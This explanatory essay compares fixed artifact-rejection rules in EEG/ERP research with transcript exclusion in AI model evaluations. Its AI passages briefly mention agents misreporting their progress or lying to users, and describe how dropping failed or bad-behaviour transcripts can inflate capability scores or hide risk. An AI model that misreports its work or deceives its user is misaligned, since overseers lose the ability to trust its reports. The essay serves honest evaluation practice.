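# Fixed artifact-rejection rules in ERP research and the exclusion of failed transcripts from AI model evaluations

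## What do a rejected brain recording and a dropped AI transcript have in common?

An event-related potential (ERP) is the brain's electrical response to an event such as a tone, a picture or a button press. Researchers record it through electrodes on the scalp and estimate it by averaging over many repetitions of the event. In an evaluation of an AI model, the model attempts a set of tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the main result is usually an average. Researchers in both fields exclude some data before averaging. ERP researchers discard stretches of recording that a blink or a loose electrode has spoiled. AI evaluators may leave out attempts in which the test software crashed or the model gave its answer in a form that nobody could grade.

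Leaving material out is often the right thing to do. An average brain recording that includes blinks partly measures eyelid movement, and a transcript cut short by a server crash is poor evidence about a model. But the people who decide what to leave out often have a stake in the average, and sometimes they have already seen it. ERP research has had written guidance on this since at least 2000, when *Guidelines for using human event-related potentials to study cognition*, by Picton, Bentin and colleagues, set out publication standards for the Society for Psychophysiological Research. The standards require researchers to specify their criteria for rejecting contaminated recordings. Researchers should also report the percentage they rejected and its range across participants and experimental conditions.

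Would the same convention make AI evaluations, especially safety evaluations, more honest? Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two practices, so the evidence here on each one comes from its own field's literature.

### How researchers make an ERP

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The brain is always active, and the electrodes also pick up voltages from the eyes, muscles, skin and nearby equipment. The response to a single tone may be a few microvolts (millionths of a volt). The surrounding noise can be ten times larger, according to Luck, Stewart and colleagues (2021), in *Standardized measurement error*, so a single repetition usually shows very little of the response.

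The remedy is to repeat the event and average the recordings. In the popular "oddball" experiment, a participant sees or hears a long run of identical stimuli with a rare, different one mixed in. A computer marks when each stimulus occurs in the EEG recording. Software then cuts out the stretch around each mark. Each stretch is one trial. The software lines the trials up at their marks and averages the voltage at each point in time. Activity that follows the stimulus in the same way every time remains in the average. Unrelated activity raises the voltage on some trials and lowers it on others, so it mostly cancels out.

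The noise that remains after averaging depends on the number of trials. Suppose the voltage on each trial is the true response plus random noise with standard deviation σ, and the noise is independent across trials. The average over N trials is then the true response plus noise with standard deviation σ/√N. The teaching slides *ERP Basics* state that four times as many trials halve the noise.

Luck and colleagues give an example from one participant, who received 80 frequent stimuli and 20 rare ones. They measured the mean voltage between 300 and 500 milliseconds after each stimulus. Its standard deviation across trials was similar for frequent and rare stimuli, at 4.96 and 5.73 microvolts. The standard error of the average was 0.56 microvolts for the frequent stimuli and 1.28 for the rare, mostly because there were only a quarter as many rare trials.

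Discarding trials therefore leaves more noise in the average, though often only a little more. By the square-root formula, discarding a quarter of the trials raises the remaining noise by about 15%, if the trials are otherwise alike.

The formula covers only random noise. An artifact is voltage in the recording that does not come from the brain, and the most common large artifact is the blink. *Artifact Detection and Rejection*, a LibreTexts textbook chapter by the ERP researcher Steven Luck, reports that blinks often reach 200 microvolts and that many participants blink on more than half of their trials. One such blink among 20 trials shifts the average by 10 microvolts at an electrode near the eyes, which can easily exceed the response under study. Researchers also cannot count on blinks to cancel out. Picton and colleagues point out that people frequently blink in time with the stimuli,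 and when they do, averaging preserves the blink along with the brain's response.

So researchers practise artifact rejection, which means discarding whole trials that contain artifacts. The alternative, artifact correction, subtracts an estimate of the artifact and keeps the trial. In a simple version of rejection, software flags every trial whose voltage passes a set limit, such as 100 microvolts in either direction. LibreTexts' *Overview* of the same chapter separates *detection*, which is the flagging, from *rejection*, which happens only when the software skips the flagged trials during averaging. Because the flagged trials stay in the file, anyone who has it can average again with them included and see what difference they make.

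### How evaluators make a model's score

*Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, defines the usual vocabulary. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, such as a program with a security flaw that the model must repair. The model works on the task through software that lets it run commands and call other tools, and the model and software together are called an agent. A transcript is the complete log of one attempt, including the instructions, messages, tool calls and tool results. A grader, which may be a piece of code, another model or a person, scores the attempt.

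A model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so evaluators run several attempts at each task and average the results. Anthropic calls each attempt a "trial", a term ERP researchers also use, but below "trial" refers only to brain recordings.

*EpiBench* (2026), a test of how well agents analyse data on the chemical marks that help to control genes, excludes no transcripts. It has 106 tasks, 16 pairings of a model with agent software, and three attempts for every combination, which makes 5,088 transcripts. No output was missing or invalid, and any attempt that did not pass counts as a failure. The denominator, meaning the number of transcripts or tasks over which the evaluator averages, therefore matches the design.

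The standard error of a model's pass rate also shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts. If a model solves a task with probability p, the standard error over n independent attempts is √(p(1−p)/n). For a task that it solves half the time, the standard error is 10 percentage points with 25 attempts and 5 points with 100.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, while a behaviour evaluation tests how often it does something unwanted, such as deceiving its user or causing harm. The same transcript can be a failure in one and a good result in the other. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes 6,390 transcripts of agents built on nine models as they attempted 71 hacking exercises. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's detector for policy violations in 30%.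 In a capability evaluation, those attempts are failures, even though the agents may have had the skill to succeed. In a behaviour evaluation of whether models will help with hacking, the refusals are the good result.

The institute adds that two agents with similar pass rates can differ in safety, because one may be more prone to disruptive actions or to misreporting its progress. Even a carefully computed capability score does not measure this difference.

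### What an exclusion does to the average

An ERP and an AI evaluation score are both averages over the data someone chose to keep. Adding more trials or attempts reduces random noise but does not correct a biased choice. The average only gets closer to the true value for the kept data, which may be the wrong value.

In an AI evaluation, the direction of the error is easy to work out. Dropping failures raises a capability score. If a model succeeds in 40 of 100 attempts and the evaluator drops 20 of the failures, the score rises from 40% to 50%. Dropping transcripts that show bad behaviour lowers the measured risk, and a developer with a product to sell benefits from both errors.

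On tests of dangerous skills, such as the hacking exercises above, a *low* score is the reassuring one. A developer who wants to reassure people has no reason to drop failures and some reason to keep every refusal and crash in the denominator, or to find grounds for setting aside a few successes. Excluding failures, which can be self-serving on other tests, can therefore be cautious on these.

A single ERP trial is so noisy that a researcher can hardly tell which way it will push the result, which makes it hard to cheat trial by trial. A transcript is readable and comes with a grade, so an evaluator who looks at it generally knows which way removing it will move the score. This makes selective exclusion more tempting in AI evaluation than in ERP research, which already has a convention of fixed rejection rules.

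The danger in ERP work comes more from the choice of settings. *Breaking the circularity in circular analyses*, a paper on statistical practice in neuroscience, describes a laboratory that routinely tries various ways of processing its data and reports only the analysis with the most impressive statistics. Readers can hardly judge such a finding without knowing how many settings the laboratory tried.

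Researchers can also exclude more than single trials or transcripts. ERP researchers sometimes drop whole participants, which *Bootstrap Signal-to-Noise Confidence Intervals* treats separately from artifact rejection, and AI evaluators sometimes drop whole tasks. Even *EpiBench*, which kept every transcript, had earlier revised or removed candidate tasks, for example when reasonable analysis methods gave incompatible answers.

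### When somebody decides, and what they know

Researchers write a pre-specified exclusion rule before anyone sees the results it will affect, whereas they decide on a post hoc exclusion after the results are known. An ERP researcher who states in the study plan that they will remove trials beyond 100 microvolts, and then removes exactly those, has followed a pre-specified rule. An AI evaluator who sees a poor score, rereads the transcripts, concludes that one task was unfair and drops it has made a post hoc exclusion. The evaluator may be right about the task, but would probably not have looked for unfair tasks after a good score.

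When an evaluator sets an exclusion rule matters as much as how the rule is worded. *WORTH Benchmark* (2026), which tests how models find evidence, scored the content of 67 of its 70 runs. In two of the other three, the model had selected a sentence that did not exist, and in the third nobody could recover a valid selection. The benchmark's report lists each excluded run with the reason and states that none of them received a score of zero. An evaluator could equally have scored a nonexistent sentence as a wrong answer. Either rule is defensible if the evaluator chose it before seeing the results, but the final table of scores would look the same if the evaluator chose it afterward.

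"Fixed rule" is a loose phrase, and people use it for at least three separate conditions:

1. The researcher applies the rule before averaging.
2. The researcher settles the rule before seeing the data.
3. Whoever applies the rule does not know which experimental condition a trial belongs to, or how an attempt turned out.

Ordinary artifact rejection always meets condition 1, but that condition is weak because a researcher can average the data, look at the result, change the limit and average again. Respectable work often fails condition 2. In LibreTexts' *Exercise Artifact Detection*, from an earlier chapter of Luck's textbook, the student sets a limit of 100 microvolts, looks through the recording, and may lower the limit to 90 if the first limit missed some small blinks. This adjustment is sensible because blinks differ in size from person to person, but it still bases the rule on the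 data.

LibreTexts' *Exercise- Data Quality and Confounds* also has the student compare the averaged responses to common and rare tones with and without rejection. Luck advises choosing the settings that best deal with noise and with misleading differences between experimental conditions. This has a good purpose, because the participant in the exercise blinked more after the rare tones, and the blinks could be mistaken for a brain response. But the student sees how the responses to the two tones differ before choosing the settings, so neither condition 2 nor condition 3 holds.

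A study can also meet one of conditions 2 and 3 without the other. A study plan may state in advance that an assistant will remove every trial with a visible blink, but the assistant may know which trials are the rare ones. Or a researcher may set a limit after looking at the recording, but without seeing the labels.

The usual safeguard for condition 2 is preregistration, a time-stamped public plan that researchers write before the study begins. Paul, Govaart and Schettino (2021), in *Making ERP research more transparent*, argue for it partly because researchers may misremember, believing they made all their choices beforehand when they based some of them on the data. A safeguard for condition 3 is blind analysis, which Paul, Paping and Wacker (2026), in *Variability in Preprocessing and Analysis of the Error‐Related Negativity*, list as a separate approach alongside preregistration.

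AI evaluators can confuse the conditions just as easily. *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (2026) describes a check on each run, meant to keep a broken test environment from being mistaken for the agent's own behaviour. The check looks for hard errors, failed logins, missing data and early refusals. It happens before scoring, as condition 1 requires. But a refusal is part of the attempt's outcome, so a check that uses refusals is not blind to the outcome.

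A team could also write a rule in advance that excludes any attempt made in a broken environment, then look for breakage only among the failures. The rule would meet condition 2, but every exclusion would raise the score, because nobody would have checked for successes that a faulty grader had wrongly passed.

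## How do ERP researchers decide which trials to reject?

Before researchers average the trials, software tests each trial at every electrode and flags any that fail. Most laboratories run several tests, because a blink, a clenched jaw and a slipping electrode change the shape of the voltage signal in different ways.

### Three tests for a bad trial

The simplest test rejects any trial in which the voltage exceeds an absolute limit, such as 100 microvolts in either direction. Luck writes in LibreTexts' *Commonly Recorded Artifactual Potentials (C.R.A.P.)* that this test works particularly well for large drifts, in which the voltage moves slowly away from zero.

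An absolute limit can miss a large artifact that starts from a low voltage. Suppose a drift has taken the voltage to −60 microvolts when a blink raises it by 120. The voltage peaks at +60, so it never crosses a limit of ±100. Researchers therefore add a peak-to-peak test in a moving window. The software takes a short stretch of the trial, typically 200 milliseconds, and subtracts the lowest voltage in it from the highest. Then it slides the window along and repeats. In this example the difference is 120 microvolts, so a peak-to-peak limit of 100 would flag the trial.

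Sideways eye movements produce smaller voltage changes than blinks, so they need a more sensitive test. The front of the eye is electrically positive relative to the back, so when someone glances to one side, the voltage near the eyes jumps to a new level and stays there until they look back. The step test detects this jump by comparing the average voltage in the first half of a short window with the average in the second half. Averaging smooths out rapid noise, so students can run the test without filtering it out first, as Luck notes in LibreTexts' *Detecting Eye Movements*.

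When a trial fails the rejection test at one electrode, researchers usually exclude it at all of them. Luck gives two reasons in LibreTexts' *Artifact Detection*. An artifact that is obvious at one electrode may be hard to see at another but still distort the data there. It would also be odd if the averages at different electrodes came from different trials.

An artifact of A microvolts on one of N trials shifts the average by A/N, so a single 500-microvolt artifact in 50 trials shifts it by 10 microvolts. Many ERP effects are far smaller than that. In *Electrophysiological correlates of the flexible allocation of visual working memory resources*, Salahub, Lockhart and colleagues (2019) measured a difference in voltage between the two sides of the head that grows as people hold more objects in memory. It averaged −0.55 microvolts when participants remembered four coloured squares and −0.17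 when they remembered one, an effect of 0.38 microvolts.

By the same formula, an artifact just under a limit of 100 microvolts on one trial in 50 can still move the average by 2 microvolts. Small glances towards the objects a person is trying to remember are a particular problem because they push the voltage the same way each time. Salahub and colleagues therefore set a much tighter limit of 32 microvolts for the electrodes that record sideways eye movements. In two of their three experiments, they also replaced any participant whose remaining eye signal averaged more than 4 microvolts.

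Software has to run these tests before averaging. ERP Info's *order of steps* explains that rejection is not a linear operation, because it depends on whether a voltage crosses a threshold, so swapping it with averaging can change the result. For example, a 200-microvolt blink on one trial in 50 adds only 4 microvolts to the average, which is too little for any sensible limit to detect. Because this order is a technical necessity, it doesn't show what the researcher had seen when choosing the limit.

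### The limits in four studies

ERP researchers have no standard set of limits. Park and Awh (2025, *Contributions from Long-Term Memory Explain Superior Visual Working Memory Performance*) measured the same memory signal as Salahub and colleagues, using pictures of familiar objects as well as colours. Itier and Durston (2023, *Mass-univariate analysis of scalp ERPs reveals large effects of gaze fixation location*) reanalysed three experiments on how people see faces. Gulati and Ray (2024, *Auditory and Visual Gratings Elicit Distinct Gamma Responses*) compared the fast brain activity that patterned images and sounds produce. They studied its strength at different frequencies rather than averaged waveforms, but rejected trials in much the same way.

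| Study | Main limits for a trial (µV = microvolts) | When a participant is dropped | Average share of trials rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and Awh | ±100 µV; 75 µV peak to peak within 200 ms; 60 µV step within 150 ms; near the eyes, ±50 µV or a 30 µV step | More than 30% of trials rejected | 12.7% |
| Salahub and colleagues | ±100 µV at the back of the head; ±80 µV for blinks; ±32 µV for sideways eye movements | More than 35% of trials rejected | 21.4%, 11.6% and 13.3% in three experiments |
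| Itier and Durston | ±70 µV at any electrode, then visual inspection | Fewer than 40 trials left in any condition, or fewer than 50 per condition on average | About 24%, including wrong answers and eye movements |
| Gulati and Ray | Overall strength of the signal outside 1.5 to 35 µV, plus a test on its frequencies | Fewer than half of the relevant electrodes usable | 28.5% for sounds with eyes closed, 36.7% for images, 41.9% for sounds with eyes open |

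The figure of 24% for the face experiments is a calculation from the trials that survived, about 60 out of 80 in each condition.

Exclusion rates can vary even when the voltage limits stay the same. Salahub and colleagues used the same limits throughout, yet lost nearly twice as many trials in their first experiment as in their second. Gulati and Ray lost many trials partly because their task presented images and sounds in a continuous stream, and participants had to fit their blinks into the short gaps. Earlier studies with more frequent pauses had fewer bad trials. So a high exclusion rate alone doesn't show whether the rule was strict or the task made it hard to avoid blinking.

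Gulati and Ray also had to decide what kind of limit to use. The procedure they inherited rejected a trial if its voltage at any moment lay more than six standard deviations from the mean. This limit adapts to each recording, but artifacts inflate the standard deviation, so the outliers it is meant to remove also widen it.

A made-up example shows how badly this can go. In a set of 100 trials, the ordinary voltage at some moment varies around zero with a standard deviation of 10 microvolts, and a few trials also contain an artifact of 500 microvolts. If two trials contain the artifact, the overall standard deviation is about 71 microvolts. The limit of six standard deviations is then 424 microvolts from the mean, and the artifacts lie 490 microvolts from it, so the software rejects both. If three trials contain the artifact, the standard deviation rises to about 86 microvolts and the limit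 to 515. The artifacts now lie 485 microvolts from the mean, so the software keeps all three. If more than one trial in 37 contains the same large artifact, a single pass of a six-standard-deviation rule cannot remove any of them, however large they are.

Gulati and Ray switched to fixed cutoffs to avoid this. They computed the root mean square of each trial, which is the square root of the average squared voltage, and rejected trials above 35 or below 1.5 microvolts. They kept a six-standard-deviation test for signal strength at each frequency. Although they describe the procedure as fully automated, they also removed 1.7% of electrodes by hand because the recordings still looked noisy.

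### Tuning the limits to the data

Luck thinks many laboratories reject trials too rigidly. He writes in LibreTexts that in most of the papers he reads that use rejection, researchers apply a primitive test and the same threshold to everyone, even though artifacts vary considerably from person to person. He recommends choosing the settings most likely to lead to a true conclusion about the main hypothesis. For drifts, a limit of 200 microvolts works for most people. His group adjusted the peak-to-peak limit for each participant, usually to between 100 and 150 microvolts.

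LibreTexts gives a worked example of the adjustment, using a recording from an oddball experiment with tones. The recording had sudden voltage jumps of unknown origin at F7, an electrode on the left side of the forehead. The response under study, measured mainly at FCz, an electrode near the top of the head, was about a hundredth the size of these jumps. The software had already flagged the blinks. Luck added an absolute limit of 200 microvolts and then a peak-to-peak limit of 125, which raised the number of flagged trials from 259 to 291. He checked the result with the standard error of the average voltage, which is lower when there is less noise.

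For the rare tones, the two added tests cut the standard error at F7 by 40%, from 1.95 to 1.17 microvolts. At FCz the error rose from 0.826 to 0.844, because the jumps were not present there and rejection only reduced the number of trials in the average. Lowering the peak-to-peak limit to 100 reduced the error at F7 slightly further but also raised it slightly further at FCz. Luck had called 125 a somewhat arbitrary starting point, and he settled on it as a good compromise.

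Another careful researcher might have chosen differently from the same numbers. One who cared only about noise at FCz, the main electrode, would have skipped both tests, since rejecting blinks alone gave the lowest standard error there. Luck accepted slightly more noise at FCz to get much less at other electrodes, which he needed only to map how the response spreads over the scalp.

A limit chosen this way is not pre-specified, because the researcher has looked at the data. But the standard error measures noise, so choosing the limit that minimizes it does not directly select the largest effect. The risk of bias is much greater when researchers compare limits by how well each supports the hypothesis. Researchers could also write down the tuning procedure in advance, including which electrodes count and how to weigh them against each other, and let the limit itself vary from person to person.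 That would address most of Luck's complaint about rigid thresholds and still leave researchers little freedom to adjust the limit to get the result they want.

In LibreTexts' *Data Quality and Confounds*, Luck wants rejection to address noise as well as participants who miss a picture because their eyes were closed or pointing elsewhere, and artifacts that differ between conditions, such as the extra blinks after rare tones in his exercise. To expose those blinks, he has students reverse the usual procedure and average *only* the flagged trials. In this average, the difference between responses to rare and common tones was much larger after about 200 milliseconds. Brain activity should not grow just because a trial contains a blink, so the blinks themselves probably caused the larger difference.

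This check reveals the experimental effect, so researchers who want to do it and still choose the rejection limits blind need to split the work. For example, one person could set the limits from unlabelled trials, and another could then inspect the averages.

In LibreTexts, Luck recommends combining rejection with correction in almost all cases. A common correction method, independent component analysis, separates the recording into patterns with different sources, and researchers subtract the ones that look like blinks. This saves many trials, but they still have to decide which patterns to remove.

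### Looking through the recording by eye

After the automatic tests, many researchers scroll through the recording and remove artifacts the software missed. In the face experiments, Itier and Durston first dropped trials with a wrong answer or an eye movement, then trials that crossed 70 microvolts, and finally any trial with an artifact they could still see. *Legacy methods for rejecting artifacts in continuous and epoched data*, from the makers of EEGLAB, a widely used program for analysing EEG, similarly recommends that the software suggest what to reject and a person confirm it.

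A person can recognise a blink by its shape even when it is too small to cross the automatic limit. But nobody can define "visible artifact" precisely enough in a study plan for a second laboratory to remove the same trials. An inspector who can see the condition labels may also unintentionally be stricter with one condition than another. Hiding the labels is easy and removes most of that risk, though two inspectors could still disagree about borderline trials.

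### Dropping whole participants

When rejection leaves too few trials, researchers usually drop the participant. According to LibreTexts, Luck's laboratory ordinarily does so after rejecting more than 25% of a participant's trials. The cutoffs in the two memory studies were 30% and 35%. *Bootstrap Signal-to-Noise Confidence Intervals* reviewed 331 ERP papers that two journals published from 2012 to 2014. Of these, 152 reported dropping participants because of poor recording quality, but 105 of those gave no numerical criterion. Among the papers that gave one, the cutoff ranged from 15% to 75% of trials rejected.

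A reported trial rejection rate can be misleading when researchers also drop participants. Park and Awh recorded 25 people, dropped seven, and rejected an average of 12.7% of trials among the other 18. If everyone completed the same number of trials, the EEG results use 87.3% of the trials from 72% of the people, or 63% of all recorded trials. The true exclusion rate is then about 37%, almost three times the rate for trials alone. Park and Awh report both the number of participants dropped and the trial rejection rate, so readers can calculate this.

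Exclusions can also affect some groups more than others. Itier and Durston dropped 12 of the 66 people in the original face experiments because their statistical method needed more trials per person. The group that judged emotions lost one of 20 people, the group that judged gender lost three of 20, and the group that watched for occasional flowers lost eight of 26. Reporting only the total would hide that losses ranged from 5% to 31%. This matters most when a study compares the groups, as theirs did, because the groups may then differ in how steadily people sit or how well they concentrate.

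A percentage of rejected trials is a crude measure of quality in any case. One person's response may be clear after half the trials, and another's may be lost in noise after all of them. *Bootstrap Signal-to-Noise Confidence Intervals* therefore proposes measuring how far each participant's response stands out from the noise before the stimulus:

SNR = 20 log₁₀(RMS after the stimulus / RMS before the stimulus)

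Here SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, and RMS is the root mean square of the averaged voltage. The software draws at random from all of a participant's usable trials, allowing repeats, then averages the drawn trials and computes the SNR. It does this 9,999 times and finds the range that holds the middle 90% of the results. The researcher keeps the participant if the lower end of the range is above a chosen value.

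The procedure pools trials from all conditions, so the person applying it does not need to know which condition produced which response. However, someone may fail the test either because the recording was noisy or because their brain response really is small. Excluding people with small responses makes the average response look larger than it is in the population. A cutoff based only on the number of rejected trials is less informative about data quality, but it does not directly select people for having the response under study.

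### Wrong answers and trials with two uses

Researchers often also exclude trials with a good recording but a wrong answer, which changes what the average estimates. If participants have to name the emotion on a face, the average over all fearful-face trials estimates the brain's response to a fearful face, while the average over correct trials estimates its response to a fearful face that the person then recognises. Either can be useful, but readers need to know which one the figure shows.

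The choice matters more when groups differ in ability. Suppose patients answer 60 of 100 trials correctly and healthy participants answer 95. If single trials are equally noisy in both groups, averaging only correct trials leaves about 26% more random noise in the patients' average. It also probably selects the patients' easier trials. Picton and colleagues think it is probably best to compare both correct and incorrect trials across groups, but this is often impossible unless researchers adjust the task so that the groups are about equally accurate.

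AI evaluators face the same choice when they measure how many steps an agent takes. An average over successful attempts reasonably measures efficiency on the tasks the agent solved. But an agent that fails every hard task may look very efficient, because only its short, easy successes count. Evaluators can fix this by reporting the success rate next to the number of steps.

A trial can also be unusable for one analysis but usable for another. Park and Awh removed trials with artifacts from the EEG analysis but kept them in the analysis of participants' answers. A burst of muscle activity distorts the voltage recorded at the scalp but need not affect which button someone presses. But someone who blinks when the picture appears may not have seen it. Luck explains in LibreTexts that he rejects such trials in visual experiments even when he has corrected the blink artifact. Whether a trial should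 stay in the behavioural analysis therefore depends on the kind of artifact and when it happened.

Keeping more data for one measure than for another makes the two harder to compare. Park and Awh found that people remembered unique, familiar objects better than colours, but the brain signal gave no evidence that they were holding more objects in mind. The behavioural result came from all 25 participants and the brain result from 18. The comparison would be cleaner if both used the same 18 people.

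AI evaluation has a close parallel. If the grading software crashes after an agent has finished, the transcript has no valid score for a capability evaluation. It may still show the agent lying to its user, which is what a behaviour evaluation is meant to detect. An evaluator who deletes the transcript from the whole study loses evidence the crash left intact. It is better to keep the transcript and mark it as excluded from the capability score.

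### What authors are supposed to report

The ERP guidelines let researchers choose their own rejection limits and focus on what researchers report. In the 2000 guidelines, Picton and colleagues use "must" for rules that the committee unanimously thought apply in every case. They use "should" for rules that apply in most cases, and authors should be able to justify departing from these. Their standards for reporting the rejection criteria and the percentage of rejected trials therefore assume that laboratories will keep using different methods.

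A second committee, Keil, Debener and colleagues, published a more detailed checklist in 2014. *Which methodological details should I report in an EEG/MEG manuscript?* reproduces it for users of the FieldTrip analysis software. Authors should describe how they rejected artifacts, including the type and proportion, and report the mean and range of the number of trials averaged for each condition and each group of participants. If they corrected artifacts, they should explain how they identified them and how many components they removed. The checklist also covers the order of the processing steps.

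Trial counts for each condition are especially useful because an overall exclusion rate of 15% could mean 15% in each of two equally large conditions, or 5% in one and 25% in the other. The range across participants shows whether anyone had very few trials left, which can't be seen from the average. Readers can also use the counts to estimate how much of a difference in noise between conditions comes from a difference in the number of trials.

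The newest tool is a web form, which Šoškić, Ković and colleagues (2025) present in *ARTEM-IS for ERP* as a response to reviews that found little improvement in reporting after the 2014 checklist. A checklist with yes-or-no boxes lets an author tick an item that the paper covers only partly. In the ARTEM-IS form, authors enter the actual details instead. The form skips questions that earlier answers have made irrelevant, and it produces both a document for readers and a machine-readable file. Its nine sections range from study design and equipment to preprocessing, measurement and figures.

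These reporting rules are still weak on when researchers must choose their rejection criteria. The 2014 checklist includes an item on giving an a priori rationale for the choice of time windows and electrodes, but its item on artifact rejection doesn't require one. An author could try five voltage limits, keep the one that gave the best result, and still accurately describe the type and proportion of rejected artifacts. Šoškić and colleagues designed their form so that researchers can also fill it in while planning a study or collecting data, and record the reasons for their decisions as they make them.

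## Do fixed rejection rules keep ERP results honest?

Rejecting trials by a stated rule might make ERP averages more accurate, and it might stop researchers from keeping the trials that suit them. Evidence for the first benefit is little evidence for the second, because a limit of 100 microvolts removes the same trials whether the researcher chose it before the study or after trying five other limits. AI evaluators who adopted such a rule would mostly want the second benefit.

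### What rejection does for the data

There is a good case that fixed rejection rules keep ERP results accurate. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of artifact correction and rejection in event-related potential research*, Zhang, Garrett and colleagues (2024) tested a common procedure on public recordings of 40 university students. They corrected blinks with independent component analysis, then rejected any trial in which the voltage at any electrode passed 200 microvolts in either direction or varied by more than 100 microvolts within 200 milliseconds.

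They judged the result by the standardized measurement error, which is the standard error of a single participant's score. For an average voltage this is σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation across trials and N is the number of trials, so it reflects both the noise that rejection removes and the trials that it discards. Most ERP studies compare two conditions, and the standard error of the difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

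Rejecting a share *f* of the trials reduces the standard error only if the standard deviation falls below √(1−*f*) times its original value. Rejecting 3% of trials therefore reduces the error if it lowers the standard deviation by more than 1.5%, while rejecting 40% must lower it by more than about 23%.

| Brain response | Conditions compared | Trials rejected in each | Effect of rejection on noise in the voltage scores |
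|---|---|---|---|
| N400 | Words unrelated or related to the word before | 2.4% and 3.3% | Fell by more than half |
| Mismatch negativity | Rare quieter tones or standard tones | 4.8% and 4.7% | Fell by more than 30% |
| P3b | Target letters or other letters | 3.3% and 3.0% | Fell |
| N170 | Faces or cars | 3.2% and 3.7% | Fell |
| Error-related negativity | Wrong or right button presses | 2.2% and 2.5% | Fell slightly |

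For the N400, removing about 3% of the trials more than halved the error. The researchers would have needed over four times as many trials to get the same improvement without rejection. Rejection made little difference to measures of when a response occurred.

Blink correction on its own hardly reduced the noise, except for the error-related negativity, which researchers measure closer to the eyes. It mainly helped by removing misleading differences between conditions. Participants blinked about equally often after right and wrong button presses, but they blinked earlier after right ones. Subtracting one average from the other therefore produced a negative swing followed by a positive one, which resembles the brain's response to an error. Comparing the number of blinks in each condition would not have revealed this problem.

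The correction was imperfect and left a difference of 2.79 microvolts between conditions near the eyes in the N400 data. Zhang and colleagues estimated that no more than 0.28 microvolts of it reached the electrode where they measured the N400. The N400 effect was about 8 microvolts, so the remaining artifact is negligible here, but it would matter in a study of a much smaller effect.

These results probably make the procedure look slightly better than it is, because the team chose its voltage limits by testing combinations on the same recordings and looking for the lowest noise. The team advises others to choose limits on earlier data and apply them unchanged to new data. The participants were also cooperative students with few bad trials. Even with them, stricter rejection did not always help. When the team also rejected trials in which someone blinked as a tone sounded, the share of trials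 lost rose to about 15% and the noise increased. Those trials were usable because people can hear with their eyes shut.

Rejection helps much less in decoding, where a program learns to use the pattern of voltages across the scalp to identify which stimulus a person saw. Zhang and Luck (2025), in *Assessing the impact of artifact correction and artifact rejection on the performance*, examined 15 cases. The easier ones involved two categories, such as faces and cars. In the harder ones, the program had to identify which of 12 or 16 orientations or locations a person had seen or was holding in memory. The researchers divided the trials for each category into three groups and averaged each group. They trained the program on two of the averages, tested it on the third, and repeated the process 100 times with new random groups.

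Artifact correction alone did not significantly improve decoding accuracy in any of the 15 cases. Correction plus rejection at ordinary limits improved it only slightly, and in only two cases. One possible reason is that a decoder can learn to give noisy electrodes little weight.

Cleaning the data made the decoder slightly but significantly less accurate at telling wrong button presses from right ones. Zhang and Luck suspect that the decoder had been using blinks to distinguish them. If so, a researcher who chose the cleaning method with the highest accuracy would have left the blinks in the data.

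### When experts decide by eye

Researchers who study infants often reject trials by judgement, because babies move a lot and limits designed for adults may not suit them. In *Understanding the causes and consequences of variability in infant ERP editing practices*, Monroy, Domínguez-Martínez and colleagues asked how much the result depends on who judges. They gave the same recordings of 19 ten-month-olds to three researchers at different universities, each with at least three published papers on infant EEG. They also processed the recordings with a fixed algorithm, which they treated as a fourth "editor".

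The setup was fairly favourable to agreement. The team had already removed trials in which the baby looked away. The editors knew what effect the team expected, but they didn't know which condition any trial belonged to. Each editor applied their own laboratory's usual criteria.

The three researchers and the algorithm agreed poorly on which trials to accept. The share of trials accepted ranged from 32% for one of the researchers to 87% for the algorithm. The three researchers made the same decision on only 54% of the 806 trials. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.38 among the researchers and 0.28 with the algorithm included. A common recommendation is to rely on such judgements only if alpha is at least 0.67.

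Monroy and colleagues then analysed each editor's version as if it were a separate study. They looked at two brain responses, the Nc (a negative voltage over the front of the head) and the N1 (an early response to images).

| Editor | Minimum trials per condition to keep an infant | Infants in the analysis | Significant difference between conditions in the Nc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | 5 | 10 | In timing (p = 0.046) |
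| Researcher 2 | 10 | 11 | In size, on the left side only (p = 0.045) |
| Researcher 3 | 10 | 7 | None |
| Algorithm | 10 | 16 | None |

Two of the four versions contained a result that someone might have published, a different one in each. None of the four showed a difference for the N1.

Both findings may well be false, so they don't show that one researcher found something the others missed. Across the four versions, the team ran about 60 tests comparing the two conditions. If the conditions did not really differ, chance would produce about three significant results on average, and the team reports two. The samples were also tiny, and the team had no strong reason to expect a difference. An editor's choices can therefore decide which false finding appears, and a laboratory that saw only one version would have no way of knowing.

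The result from Researcher 2's version also depended on a later exclusion. Researcher 2 had accepted 12 infants, but one infant's average was full of eye artifacts, so the team removed it. This is common practice and probably improved the data, but the team still made the decision after looking at the average.

Part of the disagreement came from the laboratories' different minimums for keeping an infant, which are easy to write down. The rest is harder to fix. The three researchers described similar criteria for rejecting trials, such as blinks and body movements. But when the team modelled the researchers' decisions using 11 measurable features of the signal, only two features helped to predict the choices of all three. A methods section could therefore list a researcher's criteria accurately without letting anyone else reproduce the selection.

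An algorithm at least gives the same result every time, though that result may be wrong. This one accepted so many trials partly because it replaced the signal at noisy electrodes, about 16 per trial on average, with estimates from neighbouring ones. Nobody knows which trials should have been kept, so the study can't show whether the software or the people did better. Monroy and colleagues suggest that, until the field has better standards, two people edit the data independently and report how well they agreed.

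### What a fixed limit leaves open

Two laboratories can select exactly the same trials by using software with the same numerical limit. But a dishonest or merely hopeful researcher could still try several limits, and how much they can gain by doing so depends on how many trials the limits remove.

Suppose a loose limit keeps N trials and a stricter one keeps M of them, and the extra rejections are unrelated to the brain's response. The average then typically moves by √(N/M − 1) times its original standard error. If the stricter limit removes 3% of the trials, the average moves by about 0.18 standard errors, which rarely changes a conclusion. If it removes 40%, the average moves by about 0.82 standard errors, easily enough to make a result significant when it had fallen just short.

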